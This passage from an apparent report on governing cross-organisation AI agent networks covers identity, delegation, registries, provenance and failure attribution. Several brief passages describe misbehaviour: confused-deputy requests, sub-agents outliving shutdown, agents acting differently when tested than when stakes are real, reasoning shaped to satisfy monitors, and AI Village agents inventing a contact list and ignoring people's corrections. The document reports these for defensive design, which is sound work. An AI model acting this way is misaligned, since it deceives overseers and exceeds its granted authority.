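Declarations also reveal less as tools become more general. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for unrestricted settings, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. Downloads count installations, so they are only a rough guide to use. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and risks, but a browser tool can do almost anything a person can do on the web. If an agent's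 card declares a browser tool, the hospital therefore learns very little about what the agent will do.

### Authority that narrows at each step

Under OAuth, the user approves a request and an authorisation server issues a token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may do and for how long. The agent shows the token to the service that holds the data. South recommends leaving the decision to a dedicated authorisation server, so that an administrator can change permissions in one place instead of in every tool. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on the same standards and proposes that users set a policy once for all their agents.

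When an agent passes work to another, it should hand on only the part of its authority that the task requires. In the discharge case, the hospital might let its risk agent read one patient's discharge summary. The risk agent would tell the clinic's agent what level of nursing care the patient needs, but not the diagnosis. The clinic's agent would ask the supplier's agent only how many nurses it expects on Thursday night, without mentioning the patient.

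Reid and colleagues add that an agent should check its authority again before every privileged action and never take another agent's request as proof of permission. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to book an ambulance may ask one that is. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. It isn't specific to AI agents, but those built on language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train the models to question whoever instructs them.

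According to South, OAuth works well within a single organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or continue working after the user has left. Chains of agents also lack a clear way to narrow authority. Even the connection from an MCP server to the system behind it often relies on custom code, because the protocol has not fully standardised how the server should log in. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* describes what is missing as a "delegation chain" that runs from the original user through each intermediate agent.

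### Evidence that an agent works

A certificate is one kind of evidence. AIUC-1 is a commercial standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance. Independent auditors assess an agent against requirements in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1 requires logging of the chain of steps an agent carries out. If the clinic's agent had this certificate, the hospital would know that someone outside the clinic had examined the clinic's practices, but not how often the agent reports a bed that doesn't exist.

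For that, the hospital would need the agent's record on cases like its own, preferably with nights and weekends listed separately. The record would also have to be long. If the agent had made 300 bed reports without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If only 30 of those reports concerned weekends, its error rate on weekends could be as high as nearly 10%.

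Staff who assess risk also have difficulty with general-purpose agents. They usually approve an activity after listing what it involves, but nobody can list everything such an agent might do. Reid and colleagues report that many of these agents never get past the experimental phase for this reason, while others are approved only after their developers restrict them to narrow tasks. The capacity agent is narrow enough for staff to assess in the usual way.

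For broader agents, Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve each plan an agent makes, or treat the agent like an apprentice and judge it on evidence that builds up over time. A hospital could take the second approach by having staff ring the clinic to check every reported bed in the first month and one in ten after that. But nobody can discipline an agent or hold it answerable as they could an apprentice, so a named person at the clinic would have to stay responsible throughout.

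### Who fills the registries

MCP's official registry opened in preview in September 2025. Publishers must prove they control the name under which they list a server, for example through a web domain. The registry's operators don't test whether the servers' tools give correct answers.

Few publishers seem to depend on this registry. Stein notes that in February 2026 the registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery, another registry, and most of the servers in the study came from GitHub, where programmers share code. Servers that two widely used lists mark as belonging to registered companies accounted for under 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The other 33 million downloads were of servers without this mark.

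Stein also looked for signs that AI coding agents had helped to build the servers. Among new servers, the share with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. It was 28% across all servers in the study. The search covered four kinds of evidence:

- a label naming a coding agent as co-author of a change
- a configuration file for an AI coding tool
- changes submitted from a coding agent's account
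- a mention of such a tool in a programmer's notes.

The study counted a server as AI-assisted if it found one piece of evidence of assistance from the server's first month, so a person may still have designed the server and checked every line of it. Reid and colleagues go further when they cite the figure as a sign that other agents, rather than people, increasingly stock the directories that agents draw on. The true share could be higher, because the search missed any assistance that left no label. However, some of the increase may come from coding tools that add labels automatically.

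In a clearer case of agents filling a registry, agents in the AI Village registered themselves in directories of agents, according to Reid and colleagues. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment.

Reviewers can no longer infer from a publisher's name in a registry that a person wrote or even read a tool's code. The number of tools also grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to more than 177,000 in February 2026. Reviewing each new tool for ten minutes would take about 29,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 16 people. A large registry could afford that, but it would have to review tools again whenever publishers updated them.

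### Removing an agent

Suppose the hospital learns that the clinic's agent has been reporting beds in a closed ward. If the hospital runs the authorisation server, it can cancel the agent's token and refuse further messages. Other organisations may keep accepting it until they hear about the problem or the agent's credentials expire.

If the hospital withdraws a 24-hour credential at a random moment and recipients rely only on its expiry time, the agent stays active for another 12 hours on average. One-hour credentials reduce this to half an hour, but each agent then needs 24 renewals a day. South warns that long tasks may outlast their tokens, and that renewing a token must not give an agent more access than it needs.

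An agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its work. Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. They recommend passing a shutdown signal down to all of them and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

Removing an agent does not withdraw what it has already reported. A bed number it gave on Monday may have become part of the recommendation "transfer on Thursday", which the coordinator would still see after the hospital had removed the agent. The hospital would have to find and rerun every open recommendation that relied on the agent, which it can do only if it records where each recommendation came from.

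US government work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing login standards to agents, and asked for comments.

| Step | Specified | Implemented | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
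| Identity tied to a principal | OAuth 2.1 login for MCP | Agent accounts within one organisation | Common agent identities across organisations (OIDC-A); NIST's demonstration project |
| Declared capabilities | A2A agent cards | Cards that each provider writes for its own agents | Checks by outsiders that a card is accurate |
| Narrowing authority | Permissions and time limits in OAuth tokens | Access within one organisation | A verifiable chain through several agents |
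| Evidence of testing | AIUC-1 | Audits of single agents | Routine joint tests across organisations |
| Registry entry | Proof of control over a name in the MCP registry | The MCP registry, Smithery and private lists | One registry that covers most agents |
| Revocation | Expiry and cancellation of tokens | Removal within one organisation | A reliable way to tell everyone who might accept the agent |

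### How the supplier's agent gets in

Suppose the hospital carries out every step properly for the clinic's capacity agent. The agent has its own verified identity, and a named manager at the clinic answers for it. Its card lists only bed reports. It has no authority to book transport or read patient files, an auditor has certified it, and it appears in the regional registry. The supplier's agent, which nobody at the hospital has heard of, can still determine whether the coordinator sees "Thursday".

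A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their internal workings or the tools they use, so the clinic hasn't concealed anything. This suits companies with trade secrets, few of which would join a network that forced them to publish everything. But to the hospital, a staffing forecast that the clinic bought from a supplier looks the same as one that the clinic's own staff drew up.

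Better control over authority wouldn't reveal the supplier either. Permissions pass outwards from the hospital, while results travel back to it. The supplier's agent needs no patient data and no permission from the hospital, so the hospital never has to issue it a token and there is no delegation chain to check. The more carefully the clinic limits what it passes on, the less reason the hospital has to learn about the supplier. Login standards control who can read or change the hospital's data, but the coordinator's problem is that someone else's data has changed her advice.

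### Approval for an agent that no longer exists

The clinic's agent can also change after the hospital has approved it. Its developers may replace the model, rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool. Reid and colleagues point out that some agents can acquire new tools and channels while they are running, so they become able to do more than anyone approved. Outsiders may not notice such changes. Stein, for instance, collected each MCP server's documentation on a single date, so the study can't show how individual servers changed.

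The hospital could approve a specific version and require notice of any change. The clinic could also keep 50 old bed requests with known answers and rerun them after each update. Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed internal baseline of this kind because it reveals drift in an agent even while the agent's environment changes. They also recommend updating the tests, because a fixed set eventually stops resembling the cases the agent handles. In their example, a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of other booking agents, but six months later it is competing with dozens of them for the same few slots.

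Authority can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiations, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a deal above the new limit. The seller may already be acting on the deal, so the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the commitment or a cooling-off period would have prevented this.

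Something similar could easily happen in the discharge case. Suppose the insurer's agent opens this patient's case on Friday and checks its mandate then. On Monday the insurer decides that the agent may no longer approve lighter care for patients who live alone. On Tuesday the agent sends its approval without checking again. The approval comes from a properly admitted agent and looks like any other, so the coordinator has no reason to question it.

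### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the clinic tests its agent on 200 past dates and finds that it always reports correctly whether a bed was available. The hospital tests its own agent on 200 past patients, with the correct bed information, and the advice is always sound. Each organisation approves its agent. But at the clinic "available" means empty, while at the hospital it means empty and staffed. Once the agents are connected, they recommend transfers to beds without a night nurse.

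A common message format wouldn't reveal the problem, because both agents use the same field and the same word "yes". Reid and colleagues suggest that participants should agree on definitions for labels that organisations may understand differently, such as "deadline" and "authorised". But people tend to define the words they expect to cause trouble, and "available" may not be one of them.

The participants would have to test their agents together to find such failures. Reid and colleagues propose that the participants' agreement should require joint testing and provide a shared test environment whose results they can all see. The region could invent patients and run the hospital's, the insurer's and the clinic's agents on them, using the versions that each organisation actually uses. It could include nights when the shift isn't filled, and introduce faults such as a late message, two contradictory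 results or an unresponsive agent. It would then see whether the network catches the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

This takes a lot of work. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so the region would have to repeat every case. Forty patients, five kinds of fault and ten repeats make 2,000 runs, and someone has to judge the advice from each. The results also go out of date quickly. If four principals each update their agent once a month on different days, the network changes 48 times a year, or about once a week.

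No participant can run such a test alone, since each controls only its own agents. Even a joint test covers only the agents that someone thought to include. If the clinic gives its agent old staffing forecasts from a file, the test can't show what happens when the supplier's agent makes a mistake. Still, the hospital might learn about the supplier while preparing for the test, since somebody has to ask where the forecasts come from.

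If joint testing isn't possible, the hospital can simulate the other agents. It could build several versions of the clinic's agent, including one that answers late and one that leaves out conditions, and check how its own agent responds. Reid and colleagues consider this a weaker fallback. They suggest, among other options, using copies of one's own agent as stand-ins. This is easy, but a copy of the hospital's agent would probably interpret "available" as the hospital does, so the test would miss failures that occur in the real network when the clinic's agent interprets the word differently. Simulation is best at revealing faults that the hospital can already imagine.

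Any test is also less reliable when the agent's principal has something to gain. Reid and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do in use. No number of tests can prove that an agent will never do something, although a single example proves that it can, and an agent may behave differently when the incentives change. The insurer's agent might recommend suitable care for the invented patients in a test but less care for real patients, when real money is at stake. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare the agent's recommendations for real patients with those it made in the test.

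There is little evidence so far on how well joint testing works. Reid and colleagues say their controls could help in principle, and report that several groups are still building shared test environments. Existing methods mostly use simulations that are much simpler than the systems people deploy. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran scenarios fairly close to a joint test, in which each agent had its own sealed environment and private documents, and found many failures between agents. But one team ran every agent, so the scenarios don't show whether rival organisations would cooperate.

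### What each setting lets an organisation require

When one organisation governs the whole network, it can require everything described so far. If a single health authority ran the hospital, the clinic and the insurance scheme, it could refuse to connect any agent without a named owner and a list of sources. It could also test the whole network before every update and shut down any agent immediately. The obstacles would be cost and the number of situations to test.

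Under federated governance, an organisation can require only what the agreement says, so it has to negotiate its demands before it joins. The regional agreement could oblige each participant to name a responsible person, disclose its agent's model and main data sources, announce changes in advance and take part in joint tests. The hospital still couldn't inspect the insurer's agent to check its disclosures, but it could ask for attestations, which are verifiable statements about an agent, such as which model version it runs. The hospital would also need some bargaining power. If the clinic has the only rehabilitation beds in the area, the hospital can hardly exclude the clinic's agent for missing a test.

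Payment networks show that admission across organisations can work for a narrow task. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and some bank customers there can now authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. They all accept Mastercard's rules, and a payment is much easier to define than advice about a patient. South worries that vendors elsewhere will each develop their own identity systems, and that a hospital would then need a separate connection for every partner, each with its own weaknesses.

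In an open environment, an organisation can set conditions only for its own dealings. It can ask unknown agents for credentials and turn away those that have none, but it can't make anyone issue credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with websites, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made security certificates almost universal. They know of no equivalent for agents, and no organisation has both the standing and the funding to create one.

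Counting agents is misleading when their identities are not dependable. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 agents each. Ten agents that vouch for an unknown agent may all belong to the same person, so their agreement may carry no more weight than one opinion.

In the discharge case, the hospital can't set conditions for the supplier, but it can set them for the clinic. The regional agreement could require each participant to name every outside agent whose results its agent uses, and to demand the same from those agents' principals. The clinic would then have to tell the hospital about the supplier, and the supplier would have to tell the clinic if its forecast relied on another agent. The list would show only which sources an agent may use, but the coordinator would also need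 to know which ones it used for this patient.

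## How a recommendation is traced to its sources, and how well tracing works

To find out which sources the agents used for this patient, the coordinator needs a record made as they worked. Much of the groundwork for such records predates language models. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's technical standards body, published PROV, a general model of provenance. Dublin Core, an organisation for data-description standards, lists scientific reproducibility, audit trails and regulatory compliance among PROV's uses.

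### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM*, which defines the model, describes the history of a piece of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or some other thing, such as a risk score or a bed report. An activity, such as deciding what a policy covers, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anyone or anything responsible for an entity or an activity, so the term covers the coordinator and the hospital as well as AI agents.

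Named relations connect the three. A short record for the discharge case could look like this:

| Statement | In plain words | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| wasAttributedTo(regional score, health authority) | The health authority is responsible for the score | Health authority |
| used(estimate risk, regional score) | The hospital's risk estimate used the score | Hospital |
| wasGeneratedBy(risk estimate, estimate risk) | That activity produced the risk estimate | Hospital |
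| used(decide cover, regional score) | The coverage decision used the same score | Insurer |
| wasGeneratedBy(coverage result, decide cover) | That activity produced the coverage result | Insurer |
| wasAssociatedWith(decide cover, coverage agent) | The coverage agent carried out the activity | Insurer |
| actedOnBehalfOf(coverage agent, insurer) | The coverage agent worked for the insurer | Insurer |
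| wasDerivedFrom(bed report, staffing forecast) | The bed report depends on the supplier's forecast | Clinic |
| used(write advice, risk estimate), and likewise for the coverage result and the bed report | The advice combined three results | Hospital |
| wasGeneratedBy(transfer on Thursday, write advice) | That activity produced the advice | Hospital |

A program can start at the recommendation, "transfer on Thursday", and follow the statements backwards to the risk estimate, the coverage result and the bed report. The risk estimate and the coverage result both trace back to the regional score, so the hospital's and the insurer's agents are not independent. The bed report traces back to the supplier's forecast. The hospital's own rows show that its agent used the score and that the advice combined three results, but not that the insurer's agent used the same score or that the bed report depends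 on a supplier's forecast.

The search works only if the hospital and the insurer use the same identifier for the score. If the insurer records it under a different one, such as "frailty index 7", the search can't connect the two paths. PROV has a relation for stating that two entities describe the same thing, but someone first has to notice that they do.

"Used" also shows only that the coverage agent read the score, not whether the score changed the result. A court asking whether the insurer "draws strongly" on the score, as in the SCHUFA case, would need more evidence than this record provides.

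### Records for AI agents and for patients

Researchers have extended PROV many times. *PROV-DfA* records what people do when they steer a computer workflow, and *PROV-ML* covers the training and evaluation of models. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) adds AI agents that steer a workflow themselves, because older extensions for software agents predate language models and lack the concepts to describe how these models work. A useful record for the risk agent would include its instructions, its model version, each tool it called and what the tool returned.

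*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, assesses how much of this PROV can already express. Relations such as "use", "generate" and "derive" carry over unchanged. Others, such as "trigger" and "invalidate", need a stricter meaning than PROV gives them. The survey classes only relations such as "support" and "contradict" as new, because they depend on the content of the data and not just on how it was produced.

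These new relations would be the most useful ones for the coordinator. A record could show that the ward nurse's note contradicts the risk estimate, which would give the coordinator a reason to check it. But somebody has to judge whether two texts contradict each other, while software can automatically log that an agent opened a file. If another language model makes that judgement, the provenance record will include that model's opinion, which may be wrong.

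Hospitals can already record provenance in FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. Its Provenance resource, which draws on PROV, identifies a target, such as a discharge plan, and lists who was involved, on whose behalf they acted and which sources they used. It also has a field for a digital signature. The hospital could attach a Provenance record to "transfer on Thursday" and store it with the patient's notes. The record can list the regional score as a source, but the insurer still has to supply its part of the provenance.

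### Joining the records of four organisations

Reid and colleagues propose that each participant keep and sign a log of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity layer join these logs into one trail. The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The identity layer links every agent to a principal, so it can reuse the credentials that participants checked at admission.

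In the discharge case, the trail could form like this:

1. The clinic's agent receives the supplier's forecast. The clinic records what arrived, what its agent then sent to the hospital, and a fingerprint of each message. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The insurer's agent reads the regional score and sends its coverage result. The insurer records the source, the result and their fingerprints.
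3. The hospital's agent receives both messages and writes the advice. The hospital records the fingerprints of what arrived.
4. Each organisation signs its own segment.

An investigator can now compare the clinic's fingerprint for the bed report with the hospital's. If they are the same, both refer to the same message. If the clinic's segment shows "one bed, if the night shift fills" coming in and "one bed" going out, the investigator also knows that the condition was lost at the clinic. The supplier has signed nothing because it isn't part of the regional agreement, so the investigator has only the clinic's account of what the supplier sent.

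A valid signature proves that the holder of the clinic's key committed to this record and that nobody has changed the signed version since. It doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. If the clinic's agent reports a bed in a closed ward, the clinic will sign that report like any other. The clinic could also leave the supplier out of the record and still produce a valid segment.

The clinic could also write a more flattering record after a bad transfer and sign that instead, since it still has the key. The other organisations would notice only if they had kept a copy or a fingerprint of the original. This is why Reid and colleagues also call for a shared log that lets participants check that no counterparty has altered its entries. If every organisation sends the others its fingerprints at the end of each hour, they can detect any later change to the records.

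### Tags that travel with the data

Someone has to consult a log wherever its owner keeps it, but origin tags travel with the data. Each item gets a tag when it enters the network, and every result that draws on the item inherits the tag. Security engineers call this taint tracing, and Reid and colleagues suggest it mainly for finding the source of a malicious instruction that has spread between agents.

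Tagging would also work for the regional score. The risk estimate and the coverage result would both carry the tag "regional score, 3 March", and the hospital's software could warn the coordinator that two of her three results share a source, without her having to open a log.

A case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital environment, shows what tags could prevent. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. It asked an agent built on Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues point out that a tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it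 from a real export. It is less certain that the agents would have paid attention to the tag, since they ignored the people who corrected them.

Tags also multiply. The safe rule is to give a language model's output the tags of everything the model read, since nobody can see exactly which parts it used. If the risk agent reads the patient's whole file, its estimate could arrive with 200 tags. The hospital would have to choose a few sources worth showing, and it could include the regional score only if it already knew about the score.

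### Can anyone find the fault in a log?

If the transfer goes wrong, someone has to find the step that caused the failure, even if the hospital obtains all the records. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find that step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent systems that tried to answer practical research questions.

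The benchmark defines the fault by a thought experiment. Take one mistaken step in a failed run and replace it with a correct one. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. Where there are several, the earliest counts:

decisive step = min { i : correcting step i turns failure into success }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

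GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Tools have improved since then. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods on Who&When with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of cases. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report a gain of about 4 percentage points over the previous best. Their method works backwards from the visible failure, marks where each deviation began and whether a later step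 corrected it, and selects up to four candidates. A model then judges whether repairing each candidate would have prevented the failure.

Two new benchmarks test conditions that matter for the discharge case. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 failed runs, with everything each agent received as well as what it produced. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the original error.

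| Test | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 figures (from two different methods) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they come from different logs, models and methods. The comparison within Chen and colleagues' benchmark is the most informative for a network of several organisations. When they removed the agents' inputs, configurations and system descriptions, accuracy at finding the step fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone. They study developers who repair their own systems, and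 they consider output-only logs to be of limited practical value. But the hospital normally has only such logs for the insurer's agent, because it sees what the agent sent but not what it read.

Using a better model doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1 did not consistently locate failures better than the other model tested. The 51.1% figure in *LongRCA Bench* is also less impressive than it looks, because always naming the most commonly responsible role in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time.

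### When people disagree about the fault

Some of the tools' errors reflect disagreement between people. When two annotators for *LongRCA Bench* independently labelled the same log, they chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The annotators were graduate students in computer science and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate the logs.

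The benchmarks also follow different rules for assigning fault. Suppose the clinic's agent drops the condition about the night shift, and the hospital's agent, whose job includes checking for that condition, fails to notice. *LongRCA Bench* looks for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, so it assigns the fault to the clinic's agent. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the point where recovery became impossible. If a later agent had a duty to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, so here they would blame the hospital's agent.

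Both rules are reasonable, but they would hold different organisations responsible. The regional agreement would have to choose one before an incident, because afterwards each principal would prefer the rule that clears its own agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes. Its benchmark keeps different experts' judgements and reasons instead of reducing them to one answer.

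### What a reviewer could do with this accuracy

A tool that identifies the right agent two times out of three can still help the hospital decide whom to call first. An investigator choosing at random among four possible agents would need 2.5 calls on average to reach the responsible principal. If the tool's first choice is right 66% of the time and the investigator tries the others in random order, the average falls to 1.7. That is useful for an enquiry, but about one first call in three would still go to the wrong organisation, so the tool's result alone doesn't justify withholding payment or excluding an agent.

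Finding the step where the error began is harder. The best method in *LongRCA Bench* came within five steps of the right one in 37% of cases. A reviewer who read only the step it picked and the five on either side, out of an average of 156, would miss the origin of the error in the other 63%. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small model on the harder Who&When logs and found many answers more than 30 steps off.

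A tool that sometimes declines to answer might be easier to work with than one that always answers. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents on a related but different task, tracing faults through linked data. The model gpt-5-mini named no cause in 60% of cases but was exactly right in 88% of the rest. It solved about 35% of all cases, but an investigator could place some trust in the answers it did give. The weaker gpt-4o-mini always gave an answer. Most of its wrong answers were on the path between cause and symptom, typically about one link short of the cause, so an investigator would do well to check one link further upstream.

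Tracing is more dependable over many failures than on a single one. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, despite making many mistakes on individual logs. The hospital could run such a tool on a year of failed transfers and find that the clinic's agent comes up most often. This works only if the tool's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across the agents. If it tends to pick whichever agent wrote the longest messages, adding more cases won't correct the bias.

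All these tests start from a run already known to have failed. On Tuesday afternoon the coordinator doesn't know whether Thursday's transfer will fail, and none of the tested tools would show her. A simple list of sources and unmet conditions would be more useful for her decision than a verdict on who was at fault.

### Records that cannot be joined or shared

Records in two good logs may still be impossible to match if the insurer identifies a case by policy number and the hospital by patient number, or if the clinic runs several agents under one account. Shared case numbers, agent identities and message fingerprints solve this for organisations that have signed the agreement. For the supplier, the practical remedy is to require the clinic to record exactly what it received and take responsibility for using it.

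Confidentiality is a harder obstacle to overcome because the inputs that make attribution more accurate are often ones an organisation must keep private, such as the insurer's claims files.

Reid and colleagues suggest verifiable claims with selective disclosure, which would let an agent show, for example, that it has enough funds without revealing its balance. The insurer could do something similar with a log by splitting its record into fields, adding a random number to each, and signing a list of the resulting fingerprints. Later it reveals only the field "data sources" and its random number. The hospital recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the signed list. The undisclosed random numbers stop anyone from guessing the other fields by trying likely contents.

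This would be enough to expose the shared risk score, and the claims history would stay with the insurer. But the hospital would still have to trust that the insurer had filled in the field honestly, and it couldn't investigate why the coverage agent reached its result. An independent auditor could investigate that if the participants gave it access to the full records, much as EU law lets a court examine a disputed trade secret that the other party never sees.

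### Words and reasons that mislead

A complete, signed and joined record can still hide a misunderstanding. Suppose the insurer's agent reports that cover is "authorised". At the insurer this means cover is approved unless a doctor objects within two days, but the hospital's agent takes it as final. Both logs contain the same word and the same fingerprint, so an investigator who compares them will find no discrepancy. Reid and colleagues add that a hostile agent could exploit such differences in meaning.

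Where a shared glossary misses such a word, it helps to log both the message and what each agent inferred from it, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The hospital's agent would record that it inferred "cover is final", and anyone who knew the insurer's procedures could spot the mistake. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the agents exchange structured statements of the terms before a commitment. If the insurer's statement includes the two-day period and the hospital's doesn't, software can stop the transfer before an ambulance leaves.

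An agent's inferences and reasons are also model-generated text, and they may not reflect what produced the result. The coverage agent might write that lighter care suits this patient because her daughter lives nearby, when it would have recommended lighter care anyway. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows. They still consider it one of the best available sources, because the model uses it as working notes and some tasks are too hard for the model to solve without writing things down.

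The insurer could test the stated reason by removing any mention of the daughter from the file and running the agent again. If the advice stays the same over several runs, the daughter probably wasn't the reason. The hospital can't rerun the insurer's agent, and rerunning may help only modestly even for developers with full access. In Chen and colleagues' tests, being able to rerun the system raised accuracy at finding the step by only 3 percentage points. An investigator should therefore rely first on records of what an agent did, such as which files it opened and which messages it sent.

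Monitoring can make the reasoning less reliable. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable to a monitor, it may learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it actually does. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping monitors' scores out of training, but the hospital cannot confirm that the insurer's supplier follows this advice.

### Harm without a decisive step

The definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting one step would have saved the run. Suppose the clinic has no night nurse on Thursday and, separately, the regional score is too low for a patient who is in fact too ill to move. Correcting the bed report would still leave her too ill for the transfer. Correcting the score might lead the hospital to keep her, but the missing nurse would have made the transfer unsafe even if she had been fit. Which error is decisive then depends on whether the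 investigator asks what would have stopped this transfer or what made it dangerous.

In other cases nobody has made an error. For example, the hospital's agent may have a record that a patient needs oxygen at night, while only the clinic's agent has a record that the clinic's staff can't give it. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. They conclude that investigators can attribute such harm only to the participating agents as a group.

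Better logs don't change that, so they recommend deciding in advance which people will answer for the system, such as its owners or those who approve its use. They also suggest drawing an interaction graph, which shows which agents passed information to which others. In the oxygen case, the graph would have no line from the clinic's information about its staff's skills to the agent that wrote the advice. An investigator who looked only for a wrong step would miss that this information was never sent.

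### Records too long to read

The experts for Who&When spent 27 minutes on each log. The coordinator can't spend that long, since even 3 minutes per handoff would triple the number of reviewers a discharge desk needs. Reid and colleagues propose tools to search, group and summarize logs. They also want each handoff to include a short cover note in a fixed format that gives the sender, receiver, task and relevant context.

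The coordinator might need only two lines: "Risk and cover both use the regional score" and "Bed depends on night shift, not yet confirmed". An investigator needs the full record behind them. But whoever writes the summary software decides what the coordinator sees, so a summary can drop a condition just as a handoff can.

The hospital can check whether its records are readable by testing people on them. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in completed cases, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have stepped in. Testers would measure how accurate the account is, how long it takes, how many handoffs the reviewer misses and how confident she is. Reid and colleagues report no results from this method.

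For a fair test, the hospital needs cases with known answers. It could invent a patient, give two agents the same faulty score, and hand the resulting record to coordinators who weren't involved. Half of the coordinators could get the raw logs, and the others could get the interaction graph and cover notes. The most worrying result would be a coordinator who misses the shared score but is sure she has understood the case. If most coordinators miss it with an hour to spare and no patients waiting, the hospital can't count the record as a safeguard during a normal shift.

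## Experiments with people who review AI recommendations

Nobody seems to have run such a test with hospital coordinators. But researchers have often given people AI advice that was sometimes wrong and recorded how they responded. Most of these experiments have a single adviser, and participants can usually reject its advice without losing anything.

### Several advisers and one person

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) came closest to the coordinator's situation. Its 348 participants, crowdworkers on a Japanese platform, each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. For each case, participants gave their own answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a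 final answer. Each adviser was right in 35 of the 50 cases.

Without advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, they reached 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But they had all learned from the same 500 profiles, so a vote would probably have been right less often than that.

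Agreement among the advisers mattered much more than their number. The table shows what participants with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Wrong at first, switched to a correct majority: all three agreed | Same, but one adviser dissented | Right at first, kept their answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Same, but one adviser dissented |
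|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. One participant in the five-adviser group wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". The advisers were usually right when they all agreed, so the figures for unanimous errors are based on few decisions.

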